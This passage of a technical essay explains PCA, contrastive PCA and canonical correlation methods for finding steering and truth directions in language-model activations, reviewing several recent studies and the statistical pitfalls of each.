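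Both centred and uncentred PCA of the differences are in use. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) offer two PCA methods in EasySteer, their software for steering language models. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves Dᵢ/2 and −Dᵢ/2. These average to zero, so the result is again uncentred PCA of the differences. The other applies PCA to the differences directly, and standard PCA software would then subtract their mean, m.

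Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, criticise PCA using an ideal case in which all the differences are the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, while the first principal component from centred PCA is undefined because the differences don't vary. If the signs of the differences alternate, as in Zou and colleagues' method, all the variance lies along the vector and PCA recovers it too. Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector, in the sense that adding it to the negative activations brings them closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. Any mean minimises average squared distance in this way, and the proof doesn't show how the model's output will change.

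### Variance is not relevance

Statisticians met the same problem in regression. With many correlated predictors, they often replace the predictors by their first few principal components and drop the rest. In 1982, the statistician Ian Jolliffe warned against assuming that low-variance components are useless for prediction, and gave real examples in which they were as important as the high-variance ones. The algebra gives no reason to expect otherwise. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so the share of an outcome's variance that they jointly explain is

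R² = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²,

where rⱼ is the correlation of component j with the outcome. The eigenvalues don't appear in this sum, and any component can have the largest correlation.

Activations from multiple-choice questions show that an irrelevant direction can have high variance. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, paired each question once with the letter of the answer that matches a behaviour, such as refusal, and once with the letter of the other answer. When they ran PCA on the activations at the letter, the points always formed separate clusters for "A" and "B". Clusters for the behaviour appeared only from about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, they were visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

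Each difference in this format is approximately

Dᵢ = t + sᵢa + noise,

where t is now the effect of the behaviour, a is the effect of writing "A" instead of "B", and sᵢ is +1 if "A" is the matching answer. This is the earlier formula with the roles reversed. In Burns and colleagues' pairs, the answer word is constant and truth varies, so centring removes the word and keeps truth. Here the behaviour is constant and the letter varies, so centring removes the behaviour and keeps the letter. If the two letters match equally often, the mean difference is t, and centred PCA returns a, however small a is, unless some other variation is larger. Uncentred PCA returns whichever of the two vectors is longer, if they are perpendicular and the noise is small.

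This may explain much of what Im and Li found when they compared steering methods on seven datasets of this kind. In their plot for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative activations differ along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector. After steering, the model chose the matching answer 75% of the time on average with the mean difference and 53% with the first component of the differences. But some of this gap may reflect weaker steering, because the PCA vectors had length 1 and were multiplied by at most 3, while the mean difference kept its original length. PCA of the differences and PCA of the activations also gave nearly the same answer probabilities on every dataset, as one would expect if neither vector had much effect.

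In Xu and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, PCA raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the mean difference raised it to 56.8%. The two methods did about equally well in a small Qwen model.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) describe the opposite case, a relevant direction with low variance, in *Fresh in Memory*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. Each set was about different famous people under made-up names. Linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in the probes' training data. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 50%.

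PCA would have missed this signal. In a version with two sets, the first component explained less than 7% of the variance and the first ten together less than 30%. On a plot of the first two components, the two sets overlapped completely. In the six-set version, the plane that best fits the six sets' average activations contained 1.1% of the total variance. That is about eleven times the share of an average plane in 2,048 dimensions, but far less than the leading components explained.

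A direction can separate two classes well while having little variance, as in the earlier example of topic and sentiment. If scores are normally distributed, 90% accuracy requires class means about 2.6 within-class standard deviations apart. If the within-class variance along the direction is a hundredth of that along the top component, the direction's total variance, including the variance from the gap between class means, is less than 3% of the top component's.

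### Planted words and other people's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that minimizing the consistency loss doesn't necessarily find knowledge either. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, let z be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = z and p⁻ = 1 − z has probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe is therefore optimal, although it classifies questions by that property. A second theorem uses a version of the loss that treats true and false symmetrically. It shows that for any probe and any desired classification, there is a probe with the same loss that gives that classification.

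Farquhar and colleagues point out that although these probes exist mathematically, a linear probe may not be able to express them and training may not find them. But a linear probe can fit nearly any balanced property of the training questions if there are fewer activation vectors than dimensions, for the same reason it can separate random labels. Burns and colleagues' training sets of 600 questions give 1,200 vectors per prompt, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J, one of their models. But they usually trained on about nine prompts at once, which makes an arbitrary fit harder.

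Farquhar and colleagues planted distractions in the texts to see what training does find. In one experiment they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random after film reviews that ended in "positive" or "negative". In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. PCA and k-means clustering recovered the planted word instead. Many of the CCS probes recovered it perfectly and others did not, although they differed only in their random starting values.

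The likely explanation is that the effect of "positive" versus "negative" on the last activation depends on the planted word. Both texts in a pair end in the same planted word, so if the word simply added a fixed vector to the activations, that vector would cancel in the difference, apart from small effects of rescaling. But if the effect of the label is y₁ after "Banana" and y₂ after "Shed", subtracting the average difference leaves ±(y₁ − y₂)/2, which has the same form as ±t. Taking the difference within each pair therefore removes whatever the two texts share but keeps anything that changes the effect of the label, whether that is truth or something else, such as a planted word.

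A more realistic distraction was a character's opinion. The prompt said that Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative, chosen at random, and then asked for the model's view. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe need not represent what Alice believes. It might only detect whether the label at the end matches the one in her statement, in which case the distraction again changes the effect of the label.

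In a third experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gave her answer to the question at hand. Nearly half the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct ones. Even without a character in the prompt, asking Chinchilla to interpret TruthfulQA questions literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate, although the same answers were still true.

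These experiments show that the methods find a prominent difference, which can be something other than truth. They don't show that truth is rarely prominent. On the original film reviews, without planted words, the same methods classified sentiment well. However, a user with no labels cannot tell whether the methods have found truth or some other prominent difference.

The warning about variance seems to be a rediscovery. Burns and colleagues cite Fisher's 1936 paper but not Jolliffe. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite Fisher or Jolliffe. Farquhar and colleagues instead compare their result to a 2019 finding by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that separating the underlying factors of data seems impossible without supervision.

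### How many pairs PCA needs

Even if truth is the direction of greatest variance, PCA may not find it in a small sample. The standard model for this problem has noise of variance 1 in every direction and a signal that adds an extra variance ℓ along one direction u. The true covariance is then I + ℓuuᵀ, and its top eigenvector is u for any ℓ above zero. But when n and d are both large, the top eigenvector of the sample covariance contains information about u only if

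ℓ > √(d/n).

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that below the threshold, the estimated component becomes perpendicular to the true one as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow.

The dot products between the n vectors give a rough idea of why. For two different vectors, the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation √d, and the signal contributes a number of typical size ℓ. In the n × n matrix of dot products, the signal's contributions reinforce each other and produce an eigenvalue of about ℓn. The random contributions mostly cancel, and their eigenvalues are of order √(dn). The signal stands out when ℓn exceeds a constant times √(dn), and the exact calculation shows that this constant is 1.

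Above the threshold, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction. With γ = d/n, it is

cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ).

For d = 4,096 and 128 pairs, γ is 32 and the threshold for ℓ, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, is √32, or about 5.7. At ℓ = 10, the cosine between the leading sample component and the population component is √(0.68/4.2), or about 0.40, which is an angle of 66 degrees.

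If we knew which text in each pair was true, we could give all the differences the same sign and average them. The squared cosine would then be 1/(1 + γ/ℓ), by the earlier calculation of noise in mean differences. Not having labels therefore multiplies the squared cosine by 1 − γ/ℓ². The next table gives cosines for d = 4,096 and ℓ = 10.

| Pairs | Smallest detectable ℓ | Cosine, PCA without labels | Cosine, average with labels |
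|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In this model, labels hardly matter when there are 1,000 pairs or more. With 25 pairs, the estimate is poor even with labels, and without them the direction can't be estimated at all. These results are limits for large samples. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for fixed n and d there is no sharp threshold, and the probability of losing the true direction grows as the noise increases.

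The size of the top eigenvalue is a poor guide to whether PCA has found a signal. With 128 pairs and no signal, the largest sample eigenvalue is about (1 + √32)² = 44, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A signal of ℓ = 10 raises it only to about 46. Shuffling the labels won't provide a null baseline, because PCA doesn't use labels. One alternative is to compute the component on each half of the pairs and check whether the two directions agree, but an unrelated feature that varies in both halves, such as the answer letter, could also pass this test.

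Real contrast-pair differences don't have equal variance in all directions. If most of the noise lies in a few hundred directions, a signal outside them is easier to detect than d = 4,096 suggests. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, which would be very unlikely for a moderate signal in equal noise. But a nuisance direction with more variance than truth becomes the first principal component at any sample size, and in a small sample one with less variance can do so by chance. Zou and colleagues report that in a small fraction of their runs, accuracy fell well below the average because the few examples happened to share superficial features that the first component picked up.

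### Truth directions with labels

Recent studies mostly train their truth probes on labels, so they don't have to find the right direction among many prominent ones. They test whether a direction that works on one kind of statement also works on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical transformations of them, such as negations, and to question answering. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) note that the first paper's results were weaker on harder question sets. They also describe *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which altered the wording of the statements and found truth probes to be more fragile than researchers had assumed.

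Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four models on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, since they don't in a true negated statement. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

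This helps explain a 2024 result by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found that truth occupies a plane spanned by two directions. One separates true from false in all statements, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both explained about 33%, and in deeper layers the general direction dominated. The plane therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

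The type of task also matters. True and false statements became separable only in later layers when the task was arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", or counting how many of five cities are in a given country. Probes generalised much less well to multi-step tasks. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the probe's direction and could improve its generalisation to simple facts.

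## Removing topic and style from a steering vector with contrastive PCA

Even with labels, the mean difference also picks up any topic that is more common in the positive examples, whatever the sample size. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much harm this does by deliberately overrepresenting one topic. They took ten concepts, such as words related to fishing, from the steering benchmark AxBench. They sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, then built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

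Xenos and colleagues computed a plain steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept. They scored each vector from 0 to 2 by combining a language model's ratings of how clearly a response expresses the concept, how well it fits the instruction and how fluent it is. With the skewed set, the plain vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. They computed a second vector with a form of contrastive PCA, which had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. For comparison, they also used topic labels to subtract the topic direction from the plain vector, and this "oracle" scored 0.583.

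Contrastive PCA recovered most of the loss without topic labels, but its score was still 12% lower than with the natural mix. The vector was already nearly perpendicular to the topic direction, so the remaining loss probably has another cause, such as parts of the topic that lie outside that one direction.

Xenos and colleagues call their method Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS). It is unrelated to contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method for finding a truth direction, which is also abbreviated CCS.

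### Subtracting a background

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, start from two datasets. The target contains the variation of interest plus nuisance variation, and the background contains only the nuisance variation. If C_T and C_B are their covariance matrices, contrastive PCA looks for the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀC_Tv − r vᵀC_Bv = vᵀ(C_T − rC_B)v,

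where r ≥ 0 sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. The solution is the top eigenvector of C_T − rC_B.

In one of the paper's examples, the target is 5,000 images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of grass. Ordinary PCA finds variation in the grass, and the two digits overlap in the plot. Contrastive PCA, with other photographs of grass as the background and r = 2, separates the images into two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bikes or the sky gave similar results, so the background doesn't have to match exactly.

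In this example, the target activations have variance 9 along a topic direction and 4 along a concept direction, while the background activations have variances 9 and 1 along the same directions. Both datasets barely vary along a third direction. The next table gives the objective for several values of r, along with the ratio of target to background variance.

| Direction | Target variance | Background variance | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 5 | Ratio |
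|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | −36 | 1 |
| Concept | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Almost constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |

At r = 0 the method is ordinary PCA and returns the topic direction. The concept ranks above the topic when 4 − r exceeds 9 − 9r, which means r is above 0.625. But when r is above 4.33, the almost constant direction ranks first, because it has hardly any background variance to subtract. Activation spaces may have thousands of such directions, so a larger r is not always safer. Abid and colleagues' software tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000 and shows the user plots for a few that give clearly different results.

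### The ratio and its ancestors

Dividing the two variances instead of subtracting them makes r unnecessary. The direction that maximises

vᵀC_Tv / vᵀC_Bv

solves C_Tv = λC_Bv, where λ is the ratio itself. Mathematicians call this a generalised eigenvalue problem. In the example, the concept has the largest ratio, 4. Fisher's discriminant solves a problem of the same form, with between-class variance on top and within-class variance below.

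The ratio is much older than contrastive PCA. Keinosuke Fukunaga and Warren Koontz proposed an equivalent method in 1970 as an extension of PCA, and according to *dbcsp* (2021), it later became known as common spatial patterns. Researchers use it on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, to find weighted sums of electrodes that vary much in one mental state and little in another. *Spatial Filtering for Brain Computer Interfaces* (2018) gives the derivation that Zoltan Koles used for EEG. Add the two covariance matrices and whiten both datasets by the sum. The whitened matrices S_T and S_B then add up to the identity, so if S_Tu = su, then

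S_Bu = (I − S_T)u = (1 − s)u.

Both matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, and s is the target's share of the total variance along each eigenvector. A ratio of λ corresponds to a share of λ/(1 + λ). In the example, the shares are 0.8 for the concept and 0.5 for the other two directions.

Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, describe subtraction as an approximation to the ratio and give a simulation in which subtraction fails over a wide range of r. They also say that subtraction can fail at every r, but this can't be true of the first component if the background has some variance in every direction. Let λ* be the largest ratio. Then vᵀC_Tv − λ*vᵀC_Bv is zero for the direction with that ratio and at most zero for all others, so subtraction with r = λ* gives the same answer as the ratio. In practice, one has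 to solve the ratio problem to find λ*.

Biologists rediscovered the ratio in 2025. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, February 2025) presented it as one version of a new method without the parameter r. *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* (Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi, October 2025) pointed out that all the new versions solve generalised eigenvalue problems, which neuroscientists already used to compare brain activity between conditions. In their *Response to comment* (2025), de Oliveira and Sjulson agreed and thanked Woller and colleagues for identifying earlier work that the original paper had not cited. Xenos and colleagues knowingly borrow from contrastive PCA and also cite Fisher and Pearson, but not Fukunaga and Koontz or common spatial patterns.

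### From two covariance matrices to a steering vector

Contrastive Covariance Steering needs examples of several concepts. To compute a vector for one of them, the target, Xenos and colleagues use all the others as the background. They average each prompt's activations over its tokens, then average the results within each concept c to get its mean, μ_c. The target's displacement from the mean of these concept means, μ_G, is δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.

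For every concept they then compute a scatter matrix, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over that concept's examples. It equals

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance within concept c. An ordinary covariance matrix would leave out δ_cδ_cᵀ, just as centring removes a constant difference from labelled contrast pairs. With the common centre, a background concept counts against a direction if its examples vary along it or if its mean lies far out along it.

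The next step is the subtraction,

A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts).

Xenos and colleagues take the top k eigenvectors of A_t and keep only the part of the displacement δ_t that lies in their span. They scale this part to length 1. During generation, they multiply it by a fixed fraction of the length of each token's activation vector and add the result to that vector. Unlike contrastive PCA, this method uses the eigenvectors only to define the subspace. δ_t determines which way to push, so the sign is not ambiguous.

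A small example shows how the filter removes a topic. Suppose the target's displacement is 3 along topic and 2 along concept, with variance 1 within the class in both directions. The other concepts have an average scatter of 9 along topic and 1 along concept. Then

A_t = [[10 − 9r, 6], [6, 5 − r]].

The plain vector δ_t has a cosine of 0.83 with the topic direction. If we keep one eigenvector (k = 1), the cosine is 0.83 at r = 0 and falls to 0.62 at r = 1, 0.28 at r = 3 and 0.14 at r = 6. If the space also contains a direction with variance 0.1 in every class, that direction becomes the top eigenvector once r exceeds about 6.3, and the filter then removes the concept as well.

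### Results on three models

Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six others on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used AxBench, TruthfulQA, and benchmarks for five personality traits and seven emotions. The next table gives the Gemma results, which are scored from 0 to 100 except on AxBench. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

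| Benchmark | Unsteered | Prompting | Mean difference | Best rival steering method | Contrastive, k = 32 and r = 1 | Contrastive, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Personality | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| Emotion | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

With k and r tuned for each concept, the method beat every rival steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It did so in 11 with k fixed at 32 and only r tuned, and in 10 with k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept. Both losses in the last case were on personality. The fixed settings give the fairer comparison, because Xenos and colleagues chose the tuned values by a vote over three splits of the evaluation prompts, and the mean difference has no such settings to tune.

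Prompting with a short instruction to focus on the concept still works better than steering on AxBench. It scored 0.97–1.05 in the three models, whereas tuned steering reached 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. Steering did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks, and its performance declined less over 20-turn conversations with Qwen about five AxBench concepts. The share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with steering, from 91% to 71% with prompting, and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference.

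A language model judged most of these results, so Xenos and colleagues also asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench responses. The people ranked the four steering methods in the study and the unsteered model in the same order as the language model did. They agreed with it much less about the fluency of individual responses, where the rank correlation was 0.19.

On AxBench, the full method beat the mean difference by 0.36–0.47 points. Projection added only 0.17–0.19 points to a vector that already used the common centre, so roughly half the gain or more came from the choice of centre rather than from contrasting covariances. This makes sense because the usual mean difference compares each concept with the same set of neutral texts. Anything that distinguishes concept texts in general from those neutral texts enters every vector, but it mostly cancels when the reference point is the average over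 all concepts.

For personality and emotion, tuning also set r to 0, which subtracts no background, in 7 of the 36 combinations of model and target. In those cases the filter keeps the part of the displacement that lies in the directions where the target's own activations vary most. The planted-topic test is therefore better evidence for the contrast itself than the benchmark scores are.

### When the contrast fails

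Suppose every text that expresses the concept is about restaurants, and no other text is. We can't tell from the activations on these texts which part of the displacement comes from the restaurant topic. Contrastive PCA makes this problem worse because it favours directions along which the target activations vary and the background activations don't, and the restaurant direction fits that description as well as the concept direction does. Separating the two directions requires new texts in which the concept and the topic don't always occur together.

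A nuisance that varies in the target but not in the background causes a similar problem. Suppose the other concepts in the small example above had a scatter of 1 along topic instead of 9. Then A_t would equal (1 − r)I + δ_tδ_tᵀ, and its top eigenvector would be δ_t for every r, so the filter would remove nothing. A more varied background would fix this, but only if someone noticed which variation was missing.

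The background can also contain the concept. If the background's variance along the concept direction is 4, the same as the target's, their ratio is 1 and there is no contrast in that direction. This may happen with related concepts such as sadness and contempt, because any component they share counts as background for both. Xenos and colleagues found that AxBench scores rose as the number of background concepts increased to 10 or 20, then declined at 50. They suggest that larger pools bring in noise or concepts correlated with the target.

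Errors in the estimated covariances can also bias the method towards high-variance directions. The standard error of a variance estimated from n normally distributed examples is √(2/n) times the true variance. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 examples, and a nuisance direction has variance 100 in both. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of 6.3, while a concept with variance 2 in the target and 1 in the background has a true difference of only 1. De Oliveira and colleagues found this bias in simulations. Raising r above 1 counteracts it, but the right value can be hard to find. In one simulation, the method found the correct directions with r = 2.6 but not with 2.2 or 3.0.

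The most distinct clusters can also reflect the wrong feature. De Oliveira and colleagues applied contrastive PCA to photographs of happy and angry faces, with neutral photographs of the same people as the background. At r = 0.2, the faces formed two clean clusters that reflected skin colour. At r = 1.7, the method separated happy from angry faces, but the clusters were less distinct. Researchers can check a steering vector more directly, by testing whether it produces the concept in the model's output.

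The ratio is more reliable for high-variance directions, because the error in an estimated variance is proportional to the variance. For the nuisance direction with variance 100, the estimated ratio is 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, far below the concept direction's ratio of 2. But the method searches all d dimensions for the largest ratio, which can be large by chance. For two big samples from the same normal population, the largest estimated ratio is about 14 if each sample has twice as many examples as dimensions, and about 2.5 if each has ten times as many.

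When there are fewer background examples than dimensions, the ratio can even be infinite, because data piling makes the estimated background variance zero along some directions. Carilli and colleagues recommend adding a small multiple of the identity to the background covariance; λ plays the same role in the regularised discriminant. Subtraction has a similar problem at large r, and Xenos and colleagues tuned r to values as high as 300 for some AxBench concepts.

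### Regression and balanced data

Researchers can correct directly for a confound they have measured. Suppose a dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and 90% of the positive ones but only 10% of the negative ones are about restaurants. One way to correct for topic is to keep 50 reviews from each of the four combinations of sentiment and topic (restaurant or other), but this discards 80% of the data.

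Regression adjustment keeps all the reviews. It predicts each column of the activations from the topic label and subtracts the prediction. If sentiment and topic each add a fixed vector to the activations, the topic's vector drops out of the mean difference, and sentiment's vector shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. Here ρ is 0.8, so 36% of its length remains. The resulting direction is as precise as one estimated from 360 balanced reviews, whereas discarding reviews to balance the labels leaves 200. As ρ approaches 1, sentiment's vector shrinks to zero because the two labels become indistinguishable in the data.

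Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested both remedies in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, where they predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confound. Balancing brain size by dropping 40–46% of the participants often improved prediction, although it should have made prediction harder. In simulations, balancing tended to remove the cases that were hardest to classify. In an extreme simulated dataset, it raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. Before balancing, the classifier had misclassified 75% of the cases that were later removed and 20% of the others.

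When Snoek and colleagues applied regression to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test parts, the error went in the opposite direction, and some results were significantly worse than chance. To see how, suppose the adjustment leaves a column uncorrelated with the label in the whole dataset. If the column happens to correlate positively with the label in the training part, it has to correlate negatively in the test part, and a classifier that relies on it will be wrong more often than right. The problem disappeared when they fitted the regression on the training part alone and applied it to the test part. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this version gave better estimates of performance on new data, but results were mixed when the new data came from a different source with a different pattern of confounds.

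Balancing the design before collecting data avoids the bias from discarding cases. Snoek and colleagues call this the ideal, but it isn't always possible in brain research because, for example, nobody knows a participant's brain size before the scan. Matching people afterwards can also narrow the range of cases. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which would discard many of the strongest and weakest people. Language model researchers can balance a design more easily because they can write or generate texts for every combination of concept and topic. This balances only the confounds they think of, whereas contrastive PCA can remove others if they vary in the background data.

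Regression adjustment is also risky with nonlinear probes. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, tested the most extreme case, where the confound is the label itself. Removing it should leave nothing to predict, and a linear classifier did get worse. But a small decision tree's AUROC on data about bank customers rose from 0.75 to 0.98, because the subtraction had shifted values by tiny amounts that differed between the classes. Small neural networks improved in the same way on 7 of 10 datasets. To check for this leak, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the columns before the adjustment, which destroys any real signal. The tree's AUROC on the shuffled bank data was 0.48 without the adjustment and 0.99 with it.

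## Comparing two networks with canonical correlation

The methods so far look for directions inside a single network. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two networks by finding pairs of directions, one in each network, whose scores correlate as strongly as possible. Deep learning researchers adopted it in 2017 to study whether separately trained networks learn the same things. But with too few inputs, CCA finds near-perfect correlations even between unrelated networks. Its successors have a milder form of this problem, which is now central to a dispute about whether AI models are converging on a common way of representing the world.

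### Finding the best-correlated directions

Suppose networks A and B process the same n inputs and produce activation vectors h_A, with d_A entries, and h_B, with d_B entries. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be their covariance matrices. The cross-covariance Σ_AB is the average of (h_A − μ_A)(h_B − μ_B)ᵀ, and its entries measure how each column of A's table varies with each column of B's. For a direction v in A and a direction w in B, the scores vᵀh_A and wᵀh_B have the correlation

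vᵀΣ_AB w / √(vᵀΣ_A v · wᵀΣ_B w).

Hotelling's method, published in 1936, finds the v and w that maximise this. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give the standard solution. Write v = Σ_A^(−1/2)p and w = Σ_B^(−1/2)q. The denominator then becomes the length of p times the length of q. Both can be set to 1, which leaves pᵀKq to maximise, where

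K = Σ_A^(−1/2) Σ_AB Σ_B^(−1/2)

is the cross-covariance of the whitened activations. The maximum is the largest singular value of K. The second singular value is the highest correlation between scores that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on down the list. These singular values are the canonical correlations, and there are as many as the smaller network has dimensions.

An invertible linear map of either network's activations leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, because every weighted sum of the old coordinates is also a weighted sum of the new ones. Two networks can therefore have perfect canonical correlations even if no column of one network's activations resembles any column of the other's. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), Maithra Raghu and colleagues considered this an advantage, arguing that the next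 linear layer could undo any such map without changing what the network does.

Raghu and colleagues introduced CCA to deep learning in 2017 with SVCCA, which runs PCA on each network's activations, keeps the leading components, applies CCA to those and averages the canonical correlations. Morcos and colleagues objected that a plain average weights every pair of directions equally. When they compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off, which suggests those directions were mostly noise. Their alternative, projection weighting, gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the original activations.

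Morcos and colleagues used canonical correlation to compare image classifiers trained from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In later layers, networks trained on the true labels were more alike than networks that had memorised shuffled labels. The memorising networks resembled one another no more than they resembled the networks trained on true labels. Wider networks were also more alike than narrow ones. Chance similarity grows with the number of dimensions, but that number was the same at every width because the researchers always compared random subsets of 128 channels.

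### Correlations in pure noise

Each direction in network A gives a list of n scores, one per input. After centring, all the lists that A can produce form a subspace with d_A dimensions inside a space of n − 1 dimensions. B's lists form another subspace with d_B dimensions. If d_A + d_B is larger than n − 1, the two subspaces must share at least one line. Both networks can produce any list of scores on that line, so the top canonical correlation is exactly 1, whatever the data.

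For two networks with 768 dimensions each and 1,000 inputs, at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are 1 simply because there are too few inputs. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, point out that these values carry no information about the true correlations. If each network has at least n − 1 dimensions, where n is the number of inputs, all the canonical correlations are usually 1. Any two such networks then look identical under CCA, just as a probe with enough dimensions can separate random labels.

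More inputs help, but slowly. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review the theory for two independent sets of normally distributed data. Let γ_A = d_A/n and γ_B = d_B/n, with a sum below 1. As n and the dimensions grow together, the top canonical correlation tends to

√(γ_A(1 − γ_B)) + √(γ_B(1 − γ_A)),

although the true value is zero. If both sets have d dimensions and γ = d/n, this is 2√(γ(1 − γ)), which is 0.6 at ten inputs per dimension and 0.28 at fifty. The average squared correlation is simpler. A random list of scores has on average a share d/n of its squared length in B's subspace, so the squared canonical correlations average γ.

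These values hold for any covariance matrices, because whitening removes the effect of those matrices. Bykhovskaya and Gorin use the result to warn practitioners that high sample correlations in high dimensions don't imply any dependence. Morcos and colleagues tested projection weighting on artificial data with 200 dimensions and 2,000 points, a ratio at which noise alone produces sample correlations as high as 0.6.

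A real shared signal has to exceed a threshold to stand out from this noise, as it does in PCA. If two otherwise independent datasets share one signal with true correlation ρ, the top sample correlation reveals it only when

ρ² > γ/(1 − γ).

At ten inputs per dimension, the threshold for ρ is 0.33. Above the threshold, the sample correlation tends to ρ(1 − γ + γ/ρ²), so a true correlation of 0.5 gives a sample correlation of about 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 that pure noise produces.

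Running PCA first, as SVCCA does, lowers the chance value because γ then depends on the number of components kept. Song and colleagues had analysed this two-step procedure a year before SVCCA appeared. They simulated 30 samples of two 20-dimensional datasets that shared three signals, with true correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each dataset also had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components worked best. Keeping more made the estimated correlations too high. Keeping fewer made them too low, because PCA keeps the strongest signals whether or not the datasets share them. Adding a component never lowers any estimated correlation, so a high score may only mean that the researcher kept too many.

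Maurice Bartlett published a significance test for canonical correlations in 1941. Morcos and colleagues cite it, along with Hotelling's paper, as a way to decide how many correlations are real, but they left it for future work because it required a lot of computation.

### Samples of people and samples of text

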